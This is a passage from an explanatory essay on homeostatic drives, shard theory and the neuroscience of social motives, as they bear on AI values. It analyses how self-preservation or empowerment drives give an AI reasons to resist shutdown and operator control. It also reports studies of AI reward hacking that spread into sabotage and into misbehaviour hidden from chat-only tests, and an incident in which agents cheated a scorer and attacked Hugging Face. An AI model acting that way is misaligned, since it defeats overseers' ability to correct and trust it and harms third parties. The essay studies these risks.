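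The limit on eating works only if the agent estimates its needs correctly. The body takes time to register what a meal contained, so the agent in the model estimates the effect from taste and smell. Keramati and Gutkin represent unusually tasty food by adding a bonus that doesn't depend on need. If the bonus is 2, the unit that takes our agent from 10 to 11 is worth −1 + 2 = 1, so the agent eats it and stops at 11 instead of 10. A machine with a badly designed gauge could overshoot in the same way.

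The main support for the model is that it reproduces the results of earlier experiments by other researchers, though its adjustable parameters make this easier. Others have since built on it. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* adds an account of how the brain adjusts learned values to the state of the body, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the approach to feeding over longer periods.

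### Whether a number in a program can be a need

These equations don't require metabolism. A programmer could store the agent's energy as a number that falls over time and rises when the agent finds food. The agent would look for food when the number was low and stop when it reached 10. A functionalist, who thinks that mental states depend on what a system does and not on what it is made of, would say that this number plays the same role as hunger.

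One objection is that simulating something does not usually produce it. As Seth points out, nothing gets wet inside a computer that forecasts the weather. But a contributor to the discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* replied that a simulated calculator does add. If having a motive means valuing outcomes and choosing plans accordingly, simulating a motive is more like simulating addition than simulating rain. Seth allows something similar for intelligence, which he says is broadly about doing, though he thinks some biological forms of it might be too hard to simulate.

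Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) make a different objection in *Need is All You Need*. They say that earlier programs merely kept arbitrary numbers, labelled "homeostatic", within a range. If such a number falls to zero, the program can go on working exactly as before, whereas low blood sugar impairs the brain an animal needs to find food.

To create a closer connection, they built a network that classifies images of handwritten digits and can "ingest" them. Ingesting a digit from 0 to 4 lowers the network's learning rate, which controls how much it changes after each example, and ingesting a digit from 5 to 9 raises it. At regular intervals, the network simulates how well it would classify recent images after ingesting the current digit and after rejecting it, then chooses the better option. Its choices therefore affect its ability to learn, which in turn affects how well it chooses later.

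Man and colleagues then kept swapping the labels of randomly chosen pairs of digits. Without swaps, an ordinary network with a constant learning rate was slightly more accurate than the homeostatic one. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, the ordinary network's accuracy fell nearly to chance while the homeostatic network kept improving. But the researchers didn't compare it with standard methods for adjusting the learning rate, so the advantage may have come from the adjustable rate rather than the vulnerability. The vulnerability is also weaker than the comparison with food suggests. In the published pseudocode, a network that mistakes a 0 for a 9 gets the effect of a 9, so it can't poison itself by misreading a digit.

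The experiment also helps the functionalist case. The network runs on an ordinary computer, and its learning rate is a number in a program. If this counts as a need, then a coded variable can be a need, as long as the variable affects the machinery that regulates it.

A better reply is that programmers can include only the dangers they think of. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) notes that the surroundings of most simulated agents can do little to change their senses, possible actions or decision rules. The physical world can change any of these in a living thing. A robot in a flood might fail in ways that nobody had listed, so it would have reason to learn more general caution. This is a good argument for giving an agent a physical body, but the body wouldn't need to be alive.

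### From vulnerability to care

Some supporters of the bodily view think that vulnerability would make machines kinder. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argued in Science Robotics that work on artificial empathy focuses on recognising emotions and performing suitable responses. They think this approach encourages sociopathic behaviour because it leaves out feeling, and that AI must be artificially vulnerable and fully empathic to protect people. USC Dornsife adds that AI systems aren't even restrained by fear of the consequences for themselves, as a human sociopath is.

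But sociopaths have bodies that can hurt, starve and die like anyone else's, and they still care little about other people. Vulnerability therefore can't be enough to produce concern for others.

Having been in trouble might still be necessary for compassion. In Byrnes's account, Nora recognises Tom's misery with a predictor trained on her own misery. A machine that had never been in trouble would have nothing to train such a predictor on. But in the same account, Nora's brain can use the predictor's output for spite as well as compassion, so something else has to determine which one she feels.

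According to Science News, Man and Damasio's extra ingredient is an "obligatory link" between a robot's feelings and those of others. We can add such a link to the homeostatic model by making the robot's total drive equal to its own drive plus w times a person's drive. Suppose a care robot looks after an elderly man, and a spare unit of electricity can either charge the robot or warm the man's room. The man's comfort is at 6, with a set point of 10, and w is 0.5.

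| Robot's charge | Value of charging itself | Value of warming the room | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 3.5 | Warms the room |
| 6 | 7 | 3.5 | Charges itself |

Without the link (w = 0), the robot would always charge itself until it was full. The link makes it help the man when its own needs are small, but it still puts itself first when they are large. Designers could raise w, but the robot would still have to work out how cold the man felt, which raises the symbol grounding problem again.

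Christov-Moore and colleagues (2025) try to show how care could develop without a built-in link. They acknowledge that a drive for self-preservation doesn't by itself explain why an agent should care about anyone else. Their explanation begins with empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can influence what happens next. In a simple world without chance, an agent that can bring about eight different outcomes has an empowerment of 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. A dead agent has zero empowerment. An agent that has to survive for a long time in an unpredictable world should therefore try to keep many options open. Other agents can add to those options or take them away, so keeping them healthy and able to act often benefits the agent too.

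This gives the robot a reason to help people, but only while it depends on them. The paper limits its claim to settings where agents are sufficiently interdependent. Byrnes's objection to cooperation that lasts only while it is advantageous applies here too, especially if a machine becomes more capable and needs people less.

Their other explanation is that an agent in the physical world has no fixed boundary between itself and its surroundings. It learns which things it can reliably predict and coordinate with, and it may come to treat a dependable partner as part of itself. They compare this to the way social animals quickly identify with others who imitate them or move in time with them. Care of this kind might persist even when it didn't benefit the agent. But it would favour people who were predictable and cooperative, and might not extend to a stranger or to an operator who had just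 refused a request. An agent could also look after something as part of itself without respecting what it wants. They propose a way to study these ideas with reinforcement learning, but they don't yet have evidence that agents would develop such care.

### Resistance to being switched off

An agent with almost any goal has some reason to avoid being switched off, because it usually can't achieve the goal afterwards. That reason can disappear once the agent has finished its task, or if a replacement would do the task better, but a drive to stay alive has no such end point. The bodily view therefore asks designers to build in a motive that many safety researchers would like to keep out. Man and colleagues raise the problem themselves, asking what could go wrong with robots "optimized for self-preservation."

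Even when a need has a set point, there may be no limit to the precautions an agent might take to meet it. Satiety seems to offer some protection, since a fully charged robot has no immediate reason to collect more electricity. But a robot that plans ahead also has to consider tomorrow's charge and, as in Byrnes's example, could make sure that nobody was able to refuse to recharge it.

Maximising empowerment makes this worse, because empowerment has no set point. A robot with sixteen possible outcomes would still do better with thirty-two. An operator reduces the robot's empowerment by restricting its access to a building, and reduces it to zero by switching the robot off. The robot therefore has a reason to resist human control, even though maximising empowerment is supposed to lead it to help people.

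Designers might try to make an exception for being switched off, but it would be hard to get right. If the program treats the drive as zero whenever the machine is off, then at level 6, being switched off would bring an immediate reward of 16, compared with about 14.7 for eating until full. A hungry machine would prefer being switched off to being fed, and might provoke its operators into doing it. If the program instead treats the energy level as zero, the drive jumps from 16 to 100, and the machine has a strong reason to resist. To make the machine indifferent, a designer would need to set a different value for the drive when off at each level of charge.

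A machine could also learn to treat being switched off as something like sleep. Christov-Moore and colleagues define an agent's death as a state from which, in its own model of the world, it cannot continue. A machine that expects its operators to restart it unharmed needn't count a pause as death. This would help with routine maintenance, but not when operators want to permanently retire a machine that has become dangerous.

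Man and Damasio rely on empathy to make self-protecting robots safe for people, and propose two rules, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy". Science News calls this "a bit optimistic" and cites Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which rank a robot's survival below protecting and obeying people. Empathy could even strengthen a robot's resistance to being switched off. If the care robot expected the elderly man to get cold without it, it would have a reason to stay on for his sake as well as its own.

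Designers can get some of the benefits of homeostasis without giving a machine a drive to survive. Satiety and trade-offs come from the shape of the reward function, which doesn't have to measure the machine's own condition. For example, a business system could stop gaining reward once profits reached a set point, and then turn to other aims. It would still have a reason to avoid being switched off while profits were at risk, but it would not value its survival for its own sake.

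## The case that experience matters more than innate circuits

A robot with an innate drive to keep its battery charged still has to learn which people to trust, based on who recharges it and who unplugs it. A robot with the same drive in another building might learn to trust different people. Some researchers think most of what any agent values comes from its history. If they are right, knowing every detail of an agent's innate drives might not be enough to tell what it wants.

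Shard theory is a well-known version of this view in AI safety. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in 2022. AXRP (2023), a podcast that interviewed Pope, describes it as a perspective on what AI training has in common with how people learn within a lifetime. Pope and Turner study people because humans are the only general intelligence known to develop human values, so how children acquire those values is some of the best evidence on how a machine might.

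### How a learner acquires several motives

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Turner worked, describes someone whose reward circuitry activates when they see a friend smile. The brain then assigns credit by strengthening the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, thoughts of this kind come up readily and influence what the person does. Pope and Turner call this influence a shard, and it is active mainly in situations like those that formed it.

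An adult has many shards, which in effect bid for and against plans. Suppose Nora is five years old and there is one pouch of juice left. Past rewards have given her a shard that bids for drinking juice and another that bids for pleasing her friend. With some invented numbers, her choice might depend on the situation like this:

| Situation | Bid for drinking the juice | Bid for giving it to her friend | What Nora does |
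|---|---|---|---|
| Thirsty, friend beside her | 2 | 3 | Gives it away |
| Thirsty, friend in another room | 2 | 1 | Drinks it |
| Not thirsty, friend in another room | 0.5 | 1 | Saves it for her friend |

Past rewards strengthened both shards, but Nora doesn't need to think about reward when she chooses. Suppose someone offers her a device that stimulates her reward circuitry directly. A planner that cared only about total future reward would accept it. Nora has never used such a device, so none of her shards bids for it, and her friendship shard will bid against it if she expects it to make her forget her friends. Turner argues more generally that reward shapes a learner without necessarily becoming what the learner wants.

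If Nora tried the device, though, she might acquire a shard for using it again. Under shard theory, then, an agent can come to want reward itself as one motive among several, but this isn't automatic.

Byrnes accepts that learned desires can differ from the reward function, as when a person refuses an addictive drug, but he expects a learner to settle eventually into habits that suit its rewards. A shard theorist can reply that an agent with some foresight will avoid experiences that would change its values. Developers might even let a machine control its own reward once its values were good, and the machine would use that control to preserve those values. Byrnes points out that people can't edit their own brainstems, and that most don't try to stop their values from drifting. Human childhoods therefore can't show whether a machine would succeed in preserving its values.

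A 2024 assessment, *Shard theory*, compares the process to conditioning and objects that it leaves out top-down influences on what people value. For example, someone might stop eating meat after reading an argument, without having had a bad experience with meat. A theory in which rewards strengthen the thoughts that came before them can try to explain this through older motives, such as concern for animals, but the argument still accounts for much of the change.

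### Learned concepts and the genome

Turner gives innate circuits a smaller role mainly because of a version of the symbol grounding problem. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner (2022) compares evolution to a developer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will probably form a concept of a tree as it learns, but nobody knows before training which parts of the network will represent it. So the developer can't write a program in advance that finds the concept and rewards thoughts about trees.

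Turner infers that a person's genes can't build a circuit that fires exactly when that person is thinking about death, someone else's status or cheating on a partner. But they could build a detector for cute faces, because the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye are in predictable places.

One possible solution is that brains develop so similarly that each concept ends up in about the same place in everyone. Turner replies that people blind from birth use their brain areas very differently, so their concept of a person is probably somewhere else. If caring about people depended on a circuit connected to the usual place, people born blind would not care about anybody, but they care about others as much as sighted people do.

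Turner concludes that genes specify relatively simple machinery, such as the brain's learning systems and the settings each region learns with, and that most values come from what this machinery does with experience. He at first put the chance that the genome had some more direct access to such thoughts at under 4%. He raised it to about 8% after talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, then lowered it to 3%, partly because of a 1950s dispute about pecking in chicks. Researchers had traced the pecking, which looked innate, to movements the chicks made inside the egg.

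Byrnes accepts most of the premise. He makes the same argument about the concept of a friend, and he doubts that people have an innate fear of death. But he thinks this rules out only fixed wiring, since genes could still connect a circuit to a learned concept indirectly, through a learning algorithm. A reader of Turner's post suggested, for example, that the genome could store around ten pictures of trees. Once the brain had learned about trees, a circuit could connect to whichever neurons responded most strongly to the pictures. Byrnes's thought assessors are a more realistic version, because a crude detector, such as the one for skittering things, picks out examples as they occur.

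Turner answered that schemes like this are possible in theory but would probably fail in practice. Imprinting in young geese shows that at least one of them works, although he notes that it relies on what the geese see directly, which he never considered inaccessible to the genome. He finds it much harder to think of a cue that could identify being cheated reliably enough to explain why people care so much about punishing cheats. Byrnes tries to explain anger and approval without such a cue, but his explanation depends on the part of his circuit that he has worked out least.

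Another reader argued that evolution didn't need to search the cortex for concepts, because animals had circuits that regulated their bodies and kept them out of danger long before they had a cortex. The newer parts of the brain learn partly by predicting signals from the body, so thinking about an armed stranger brings on the old bodily fear. Turner expected some of this to happen but asked for evidence that it extended to abstract concepts. The example of the stranger shows that a thought can trigger an innate reaction, but not how much of a person's morality depends on such reactions.

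Much of the remaining disagreement is about how complicated the innate part is. Pope and Turner describe it as crude reward circuitry. Byrnes guesses that describing it would take thousands of lines of code, while a full description of what one adult wants would take millions or billions. Both sides can therefore agree that people learn nearly all their particular desires, and that no gene makes anyone like a particular river or neighbour. But Byrnes thinks a few of those thousands of lines make us care about other people's feelings, and that without them no upbringing would produce compassion. If he is right, whether Nora can love anyone depends heavily on the innate details, even though they have little influence on whom she loves.

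### Upbringing, culture and inheritance

Experience affects how kindly people behave. *The Formation of Prosociality* (Kosse, Deckers and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which randomly chosen primary-school children in Germany had a mentor for a year. The mentored children became more pro-social than the control group, and the difference remained at a two-year follow-up. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the children's genes or families explain the result.

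Cultures can differ greatly in how people share money. For *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), Henrich, Boyd and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies. One player offers another a share of some money, and both get nothing if the second player refuses. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Offers tended to be higher in groups that traded more and depended more on cooperation.

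A high offer isn't always generous, because a selfish player will also offer a lot where people refuse low offers. In two societies in Papua New Guinea, some players turned down offers of more than half the money, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates a debt. The game therefore shows that culture changes what people do with money and what they expect of one another, but it is weaker evidence of how much they care.

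People can also mistake a local habit for an innate one. Another reader of *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* cited a 1966 comparison of 16 societies, in which researchers tested an illusion that makes one of two equal lines look shorter. American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when the shorter-looking one was about a fifth longer than the other. San foragers of the Kalahari hardly experienced the illusion. The difference probably arises because growing up among rooms and boxes with square corners affects how people see. Vision is very different from compassion, but the result is a reason not to assume that a trait is innate because everyone nearby has it.

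Byrnes's theory is consistent with these findings. A mentor might make a child see more people as friends, or reward kindness with approval. Approval reward already implies that people learn from their culture what others admire. The mentors' lasting effect doesn't refute his claim that habits follow rewards, because the children kept living among people who approve of kindness. To tell the theories apart, researchers would need to find people who stayed kind for many years after kindness had stopped bringing them approval, sympathy or any other reward.

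Twin studies also make it harder to argue that early experience fixes people's values. Genes account for part of the variation in political attitudes, for example, and the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise with age. Byrnes finds this unsurprising, because someone whose innate drives would make authoritarian ideas appealing may never meet them in a sheltered childhood, but will probably come across them as an adult and like them. More generally, people with similar reward functions will tend to end up living similar lives.

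Turner explains the heritability of values differently. Mathematical ability is heritable too, although the genome probably doesn't encode any mathematics. Genes might affect mathematical ability by changing how well certain brain regions learn, and they could affect values in the same way. Heritability counts against the idea that people begin as blank slates, a view Pope says he and Turner don't hold. It can't show whether the genes act through particular social drives or through general settings for learning.

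A good upbringing might also not work on a machine. Children grow up among people who notice bad behaviour and can respond to it, but a very capable machine might be able to avoid this. Turner replies that the reward inside the learner's brain is what matters, whatever the balance of power. Developers control a machine's rewards far more completely than parents control a child's. But they can only reward what they believe has happened, so they could still reward the machine from the earlier example for hiding a fault.

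### Systems trained on human text

The view that experience matters most fits large language models better than it fits people. These models have no counterpart to the hypothalamus, so any kindness or dishonesty they show must come from the human text they learned to predict, their later training with examples and rewards, or both.

Some people who broadly accept shard theory think that societies worked out their moral ideas over many generations and that language preserved the results. On this view, children learn most of their morality by learning how words and ideas go together, with innate drives to anchor it. A language model could absorb much of the same morality from text. It is unclear how much it would lose by not having the hunger, pain or loneliness that gave the words their original force.

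If language models remain the main line of AI, the biology of innate drives will not help much in predicting the motivations of AI systems, as Marblestone concedes. Safety researchers would learn more by studying a model's training data and which of its answers developers reward.

Byrnes expects AI to move on from this design. In *new version of intro to brain like agi safety*, he calls language models' imitation of human text "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior", and says that nothing in biology works like it. He thinks this imitation helps explain why such models often follow instructions sensibly. He also thinks it keeps them from working things out far beyond what people already know.

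He mainly compares language models with human societies, which developed language and science from nothing. He argues that billions of language models could not do this in thousands of years, since they can't invent language unless their training data already contains it. He also says that no current model could found a company and grow it over years to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. He expects brain-like systems that could do such things in 5 to 25 years, but wouldn't be surprised if they arrived earlier or later than that.

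Asterisk adds that current models stop learning after training, whereas a brain keeps updating its model of the world. Many AI researchers think a large enough language model could do without this continual learning. Byrnes also treats imitation and reward as alternatives, but developers can combine them. A language model with a lot of reward training might become much more capable without starting to resemble a brain. Its motives would then depend on how the rewards changed the habits it had learned from text.

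### Goals that form during training

In a November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Anthropic researchers gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where cheating was possible. The model unsurprisingly learned to cheat, but it also began to misbehave in ways that the training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage work.

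The reward alone doesn't explain this result. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, the same reward still taught it to cheat, but the broader misbehaviour largely disappeared. The model had probably learned from human text to associate forbidden cheating with other bad conduct, so rewarding the cheating strengthened that other conduct too. The study is therefore evidence that both causes matter, since the reward produced the cheating and the earlier training did much to determine how it spread to other behaviour.

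Another finding looks a lot like shard theory. After the researchers gave the misbehaving model ordinary safety training on chat-like conversations, it behaved well in similar conversations but kept misbehaving when it acted as an agent on longer tasks. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have thought the problem was gone. However, the researchers chose tasks the model could cheat on and gave it the information about cheating, so the study shows how such motives can form but not how often they do.

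An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 provides less controlled evidence. During a test of hacking ability, a large group of AI agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI to understand what had happened. Two of the three were from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third was from Redwood Research. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that within four hours the agents found a general way to cheat on the test, and that they then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept their cheats.

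The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Developers had trained them on many scored tasks, which would be expected to produce an interest in scoring, so the incident suggests that the motive came more from the reward signal than from human text. The agents presumably still learned much of what they knew about computers and hacking from that text. noze also reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, which is a reason for caution about any motive they inferred from what the agents wrote.

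Even if the inference is right, the agents didn't necessarily want reward for its own sake. They might have wanted a high score by any available means. Or training might have strengthened a habit of investigating how a task is marked that appeared only when something looked like a test. We can't tell from the incident which explanation is right, because the agents were taking a test. The difference matters for safety, since an agent with the habit might be harmless in ordinary work, while an agent that wanted a high score might interfere with any system that judged it.

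The incident is also relevant to Byrnes's view of what language models can do. The attack took days, far less time than founding a company, but the agents sustained a difficult joint project that no one had assigned them. If such systems can already do that, developers may have less reason to switch to a brain-like design than Byrnes expects.

Nobody has yet traced the agents' interest in the scorer to a cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to find out whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened this kind of behaviour. They could compare copies of a model from before and after each run. If the interest in scoring appeared only after training on scored tasks, the reward would be the likely cause. If it was already present after the model learned to predict text, developers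 would have to examine the text it was trained on.

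## Whether the brain keeps its drives in separate circuits

Neuroscientists can look for the source of an animal's motive by switching particular cells on or off and watching what the animal then tries to get. This is how they know AgRP neurons drive eating. If social drives also depend on small, identifiable groups of cells, researchers could work out what each group responds to and what it makes rewarding. Engineers could then copy a drive for company without also copying aggression or having to understand the cortex.

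This would be much harder if drives were spread through the whole brain, because the reward function would have no clear boundary. An engineer who left out details of the cortex might also leave out part of the motive. There are also possibilities in between. A circuit can pass through several regions and still be separate for an engineer's purposes, as long as the engineer can change it without changing everything else.

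### Counting cell types

Some of the evidence comes from two attempts to list every type of cell in the mouse brain, reported in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023) and *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023). Both groups cut brains into pieces, separated the cells or their nuclei, and read the RNA in each one to see which genes were active. Software grouped cells with similar gene activity into clusters and kept splitting the clusters until the differences became too small to count. To locate each type, the researchers also measured gene activity in thin slices of brain and matched the results to the clusters.

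| | Langlieb and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cells or nuclei in the final list | 4.4 million | 4.0 million |
| Mice | 55 | 317 |
| Difference needed to separate two clusters | At least 3 marker genes | At least 8 genes |
| Clusters | 4,998 | 5,322 |
| Share of clusters that are neurons | 97% | 98% |
| Slices used to locate the clusters | 101, from one half of a brain | 59, from a whole brain |

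Both groups found the most cell types in the midbrain, hindbrain and hypothalamus. The cortex and related structures, including the hippocampus, take up 4 to 15 times as much space as any other major part of the mouse brain, but Yao and colleagues found only a middling number of clusters there. Langlieb and colleagues counted how many cell types accounted for 95% of the mapped spots in each small structure. The midbrain ranked first and the hypothalamus second.

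The exact totals are less certain than this pattern. When Yao and colleagues tested their own sorting, they returned a typical cell to the right cluster 87% of the time, and to the right one of 338 broader groups 98% of the time. They warn that some clusters may not be true cell types. They also found that the deep regions have many closely related types, while the cortex and cerebellum have fewer types that differ more from one another.

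A single area of cortex contains more clusters than many of the small compartments of the hypothalamus and brainstem. These deep regions have so many cell types mainly because they have so many compartments, each with its own cells. This is roughly what we would expect if evolution had built many separate circuits there, but it doesn't show what any of them do.

### Two ways of adding neurons

Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, argue that Byrnes's two subsystems explain the pattern. They propose that regions in both subsystems follow a relation of this form:

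T = c·Nᵏ

In the formula T = cN^k, T is the number of cell types in a region, N is its number of neurons, and c is a constant. The exponent k is below 1 in the learning subsystem, so cell types increase more slowly than neurons, and above 1 in the steering subsystem, so they increase faster. As an invented example, if k is 0.2, a region with ten times as many neurons as another has about 1.6 times as many cell types. If k is 1.2, it has about 16 times as many.

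Chen and Macosko think a learning region can improve by adding copies of the same parts, much as a larger artificial network has more adjustable connections but runs the same code. They compare the steering subsystem to tax software, which needs separate instructions for each rule and exception. In one of their examples, swallowing, a brainstem circuit has to activate dozens of muscles in the right order while keeping track of breathing and the contents of the mouth and stomach. More copies of the swallowing circuit wouldn't help an animal sneeze, so each new reflex or drive tends to need new kinds of cells.

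The relations compare different regions of the adult mouse brain, so they can't show by themselves how any region grew. Chen and Macosko use human evolution as evidence of growth. In about six million years, our ancestors' cortex doubled in size relative to that of chimpanzees, mostly because the cells that produce cortical neurons multiplied more. This supports their account of the learning subsystem, but they have no equally good example of a steering region growing.

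Their paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Both authors also worked on the Langlieb atlas, and they thank Byrnes for the idea of the subsystems and for help with the writing, so their agreement with him is not independent support. The cell counts are better evidence because Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern without using his theory.

Another possible explanation, from Yao and colleagues, is that the lower parts of the brain are older and keep the animal alive, so evolution has been less free to change their many specialised cells. Chen and Macosko instead think evolution keeps adding types there, and point to signs that the midbrain has gained new ones fairly recently. Comparing many species could help decide between these accounts. *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities* (2023) makes a start by reporting great variety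 in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but the researchers sampled only small portions of each.

Some of the diversity in cell types may also be left over from development. Yao and colleagues could predict a neuron's location well from its gene activity, and the genes that best distinguished the types control other genes and help lay out the brain as it forms. Two neurons might therefore count as different types because they arose in different places, even if they do the same job. Many cells in the brainstem control breathing or movement and have nothing to do with reward, so the five thousand cell types are not evidence of anything like that many drives.

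### Whether the cortex starts out empty

Chen and Macosko also use the atlases to argue that the cortex has little innate content. The areas that handle vision, language and mathematics have much the same types of cell, so Chen and Macosko think inputs and experience mostly determine what each area does. They treat the small differences between areas as adjustments that suit a learning algorithm to particular kinds of information.

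This argument has some force. Genes can build an innate circuit only if something distinguishes its cells from their neighbours, and a distinctive cell type does that. Anyone who thinks that evolution built a detailed concept of a cheat or a rival into the cortex has to explain how genes specify the right neurons. But chemical gradients can also mark a neuron's position, and the same few cell types could connect differently in different places. The cortex isn't that simple either, since *A molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas* cites earlier work that found about 100 distinct cell populations in the mouse's primary motor cortex alone.

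The atlases therefore make elaborate innate circuitry in the cortex less likely, but they don't rule it out. A more direct test would be to raise animals without some important experience, such as seeing a face, and then record how their cortex responds the first time they have it. If cells there already responded usefully, and were not just passing on a signal from the midbrain, Byrnes would be wrong about how much the cortex has to learn.

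### A drive for company

Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has found one of the clearest examples of a social drive with its own cells. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) kept adult female mice apart from their sisters for up to five days. Once reunited, the mice spent more time together than usual, and the effect was larger after a longer separation. An hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days.

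The researchers watched individual neurons through a tiny microscope in the medial preoptic nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus. One group of neurons was active while a mouse was alone and fell quiet as soon as it had company. A separate group did the reverse. The researchers then used light to control each group:

| What the researchers did | What the mice did |
|---|---|
| Switched on the isolation neurons in mice that already had company | Sought more contact, and avoided the place where this happened |
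| Switched off the isolation neurons in mice that had been alone | Sought less contact when they met another mouse |
| Switched on the reunion neurons in mice that had been alone | Sought less contact, and preferred the place where this happened |
| Switched off the reunion neurons during a reunion | Did not seek more contact |

The last result is puzzling, because mice should stay lonely for longer without a signal that they have had enough company. Liu and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some of the relevant neurons, or that the brain has other ways to end the search for company. The rest of the evidence is strong. The reunion neurons connect directly to the isolation neurons and mostly inhibit their targets, which resembles the arrangement for hunger and fullness. Byrnes expects a similar arrangement for friends and enemies, and the hypothalamus's use of it for at least one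 social drive mildly supports his expectation.

Researchers can also separate parts of loneliness. When Liu and colleagues stimulated only the connection from the isolation neurons to the lateral habenula, an area that processes unpleasant experiences, mice avoided the place where they were stimulated but ate and socialised as usual. Stimulating a different connection made them eat less but didn't seem to bother them. An engineer could in principle copy the wish for company without the misery of being alone.

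Copying this drive would not make a machine kind, because a mouse can satisfy it without another mouse being any better off. The isolated mice wanted physical contact, and it didn't have to come from another mouse. Smelling and hearing their sisters through a perforated divider did not satisfy them, but after running through a cloth-lined tunnel 30 times, they sought less contact with real mice. The soft cloth reduced activity in more than 90% of the isolation neurons that the researchers recorded. A robot with the same drive might also be satisfied by soft cloth.

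### A drive to mate

Mating is another drive that can be undiscriminating. Salay, Tsao and Anderson (2025), in *A circuit that integrates drive state and social contact to gate mating*, used light to switch on a group of neurons in the medial preoptic area of male mice. The males began to sing, as they do when courting, and tried to mount whatever they touched, including females, other males, a ball and a toy mouse.

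A male mouse sang even when he was alone, but he needed to touch something before he would mount. He could mount in the dark or without whiskers, but not when his face was numbed. To find where the brain combines desire with touch, the researchers recorded 2,300 neurons in nine regions while they switched on the mating neurons, touched the mouse with an object, or did both. In one small part of the thalamus, about 40% of neurons responded more strongly to the combination than to either event alone, compared with 5% to 15% in the other regions. Salay and colleagues then showed that certain neurons in this part of the thalamus are necessary for mounting and can promote it.

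The mating circuit is identifiable, but it extends beyond the hypothalamus. Preoptic neurons supply the drive, and neurons elsewhere signal when to act on it. Recognising a suitable partner also depends partly on separate neurons. *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals* (2026) describes neurons in a nearby region that respond differently to males and females and influence the preoptic neurons that drive mounting.

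These experiments support the idea that a drive can be crude and rely on other parts of the brain to find its proper object. They also show that without the influence of those parts, the drive can be directed at the wrong object. If engineers copied the mating neurons but left out the recognition of partners, the resulting machine would court inanimate objects. For the same reason, a copied drive to comfort people would need some way to recognise people.

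Separating one social drive from another can also be difficult. According to *Neural and Hormonal Control of Sexual Behavior* (2020), preoptic neurons that share one genetic marker affect both mating and parental care. The two drives might share cells, or the marker might just be too broad to distinguish them. *Post-ejaculatory inhibition of female sexual drive via heterogeneous neuronal ensembles* (2025) reports that some preoptic neurons in females respond when a male ejaculates, and that activating them suppresses the female's sexual behaviour. A cell's location in the preoptic area is therefore weak evidence of which drive it serves. The atlases should help, since they divide these groups much more finely. Liu and colleagues matched both of their populations to cell types in an earlier atlas of the region.

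### Mice that tend unresponsive companions

Wanting company or sex is different from wanting another animal to be well. Several recent studies come closer to the second motive by observing what mice do for a companion in trouble. *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal* (2025) describes mice interacting with the mouth and tongue of an anaesthetised companion, which helps it wake. The paper traces the start of this behaviour to a connection from the thalamus to the nucleus accumbens. Some neurons in the accumbens responded differently to the rescue-like behaviour than to sniffing, grooming or licking the companion's eyes.

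The accumbens belongs to Byrnes's learning subsystem, where he expects innate reactions to work through learned predictions. Its role in the circuit is therefore compatible with his view, but someone who studied only the hypothalamus would miss it.

It is also unclear what the mice were trying to do. *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior* (2025) comments on a related study in which an unresponsive mouse activated oxytocin neurons in its companion's hypothalamus. These neurons can make a mouse approach and investigate, and it may simply start to lick once it is close to a motionless face. Another question in the commentary is why an anaesthetised mouse behind a mesh should activate the neurons more strongly than an active one. The title of a 2019 study of mice that free trapped companions raises a similar doubt: *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their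 Interest in the Restraint Tool*.

One could test whether mice help out of curiosity by giving a mouse two actions it enjoys equally, only one of which helps the companion it is directed at. If the mouse reliably chose the helpful action, even when both companions looked and smelled the same at the start, curiosity would be a poor explanation. Mice might still help because they enjoy watching a companion recover, but that is close to what Byrnes means by sympathy reward.

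The nearest match to his account may be *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, October 2026). It found that mice groomed cagemates in pain and licked their injuries when they had come to share the cagemates' stress. It traced this behavior to a pathway from the hypothalamus to the amygdala, and from there to a part of the midbrain closely involved in reward. Activity in the pathway made caring for the cagemate rewarding, so the mice kept doing it.

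This pathway connects another animal's distress to reward, as Byrnes's theory requires. It also passes through the amygdala, so no single region contains the whole drive. Geng and colleagues studied familiar animals with visible injuries, so their result doesn't show whether a mouse would care about distress it could only infer. Nora's reaction to Tom's text message depends on that kind of inference.

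### Stimulation and brain damage in people

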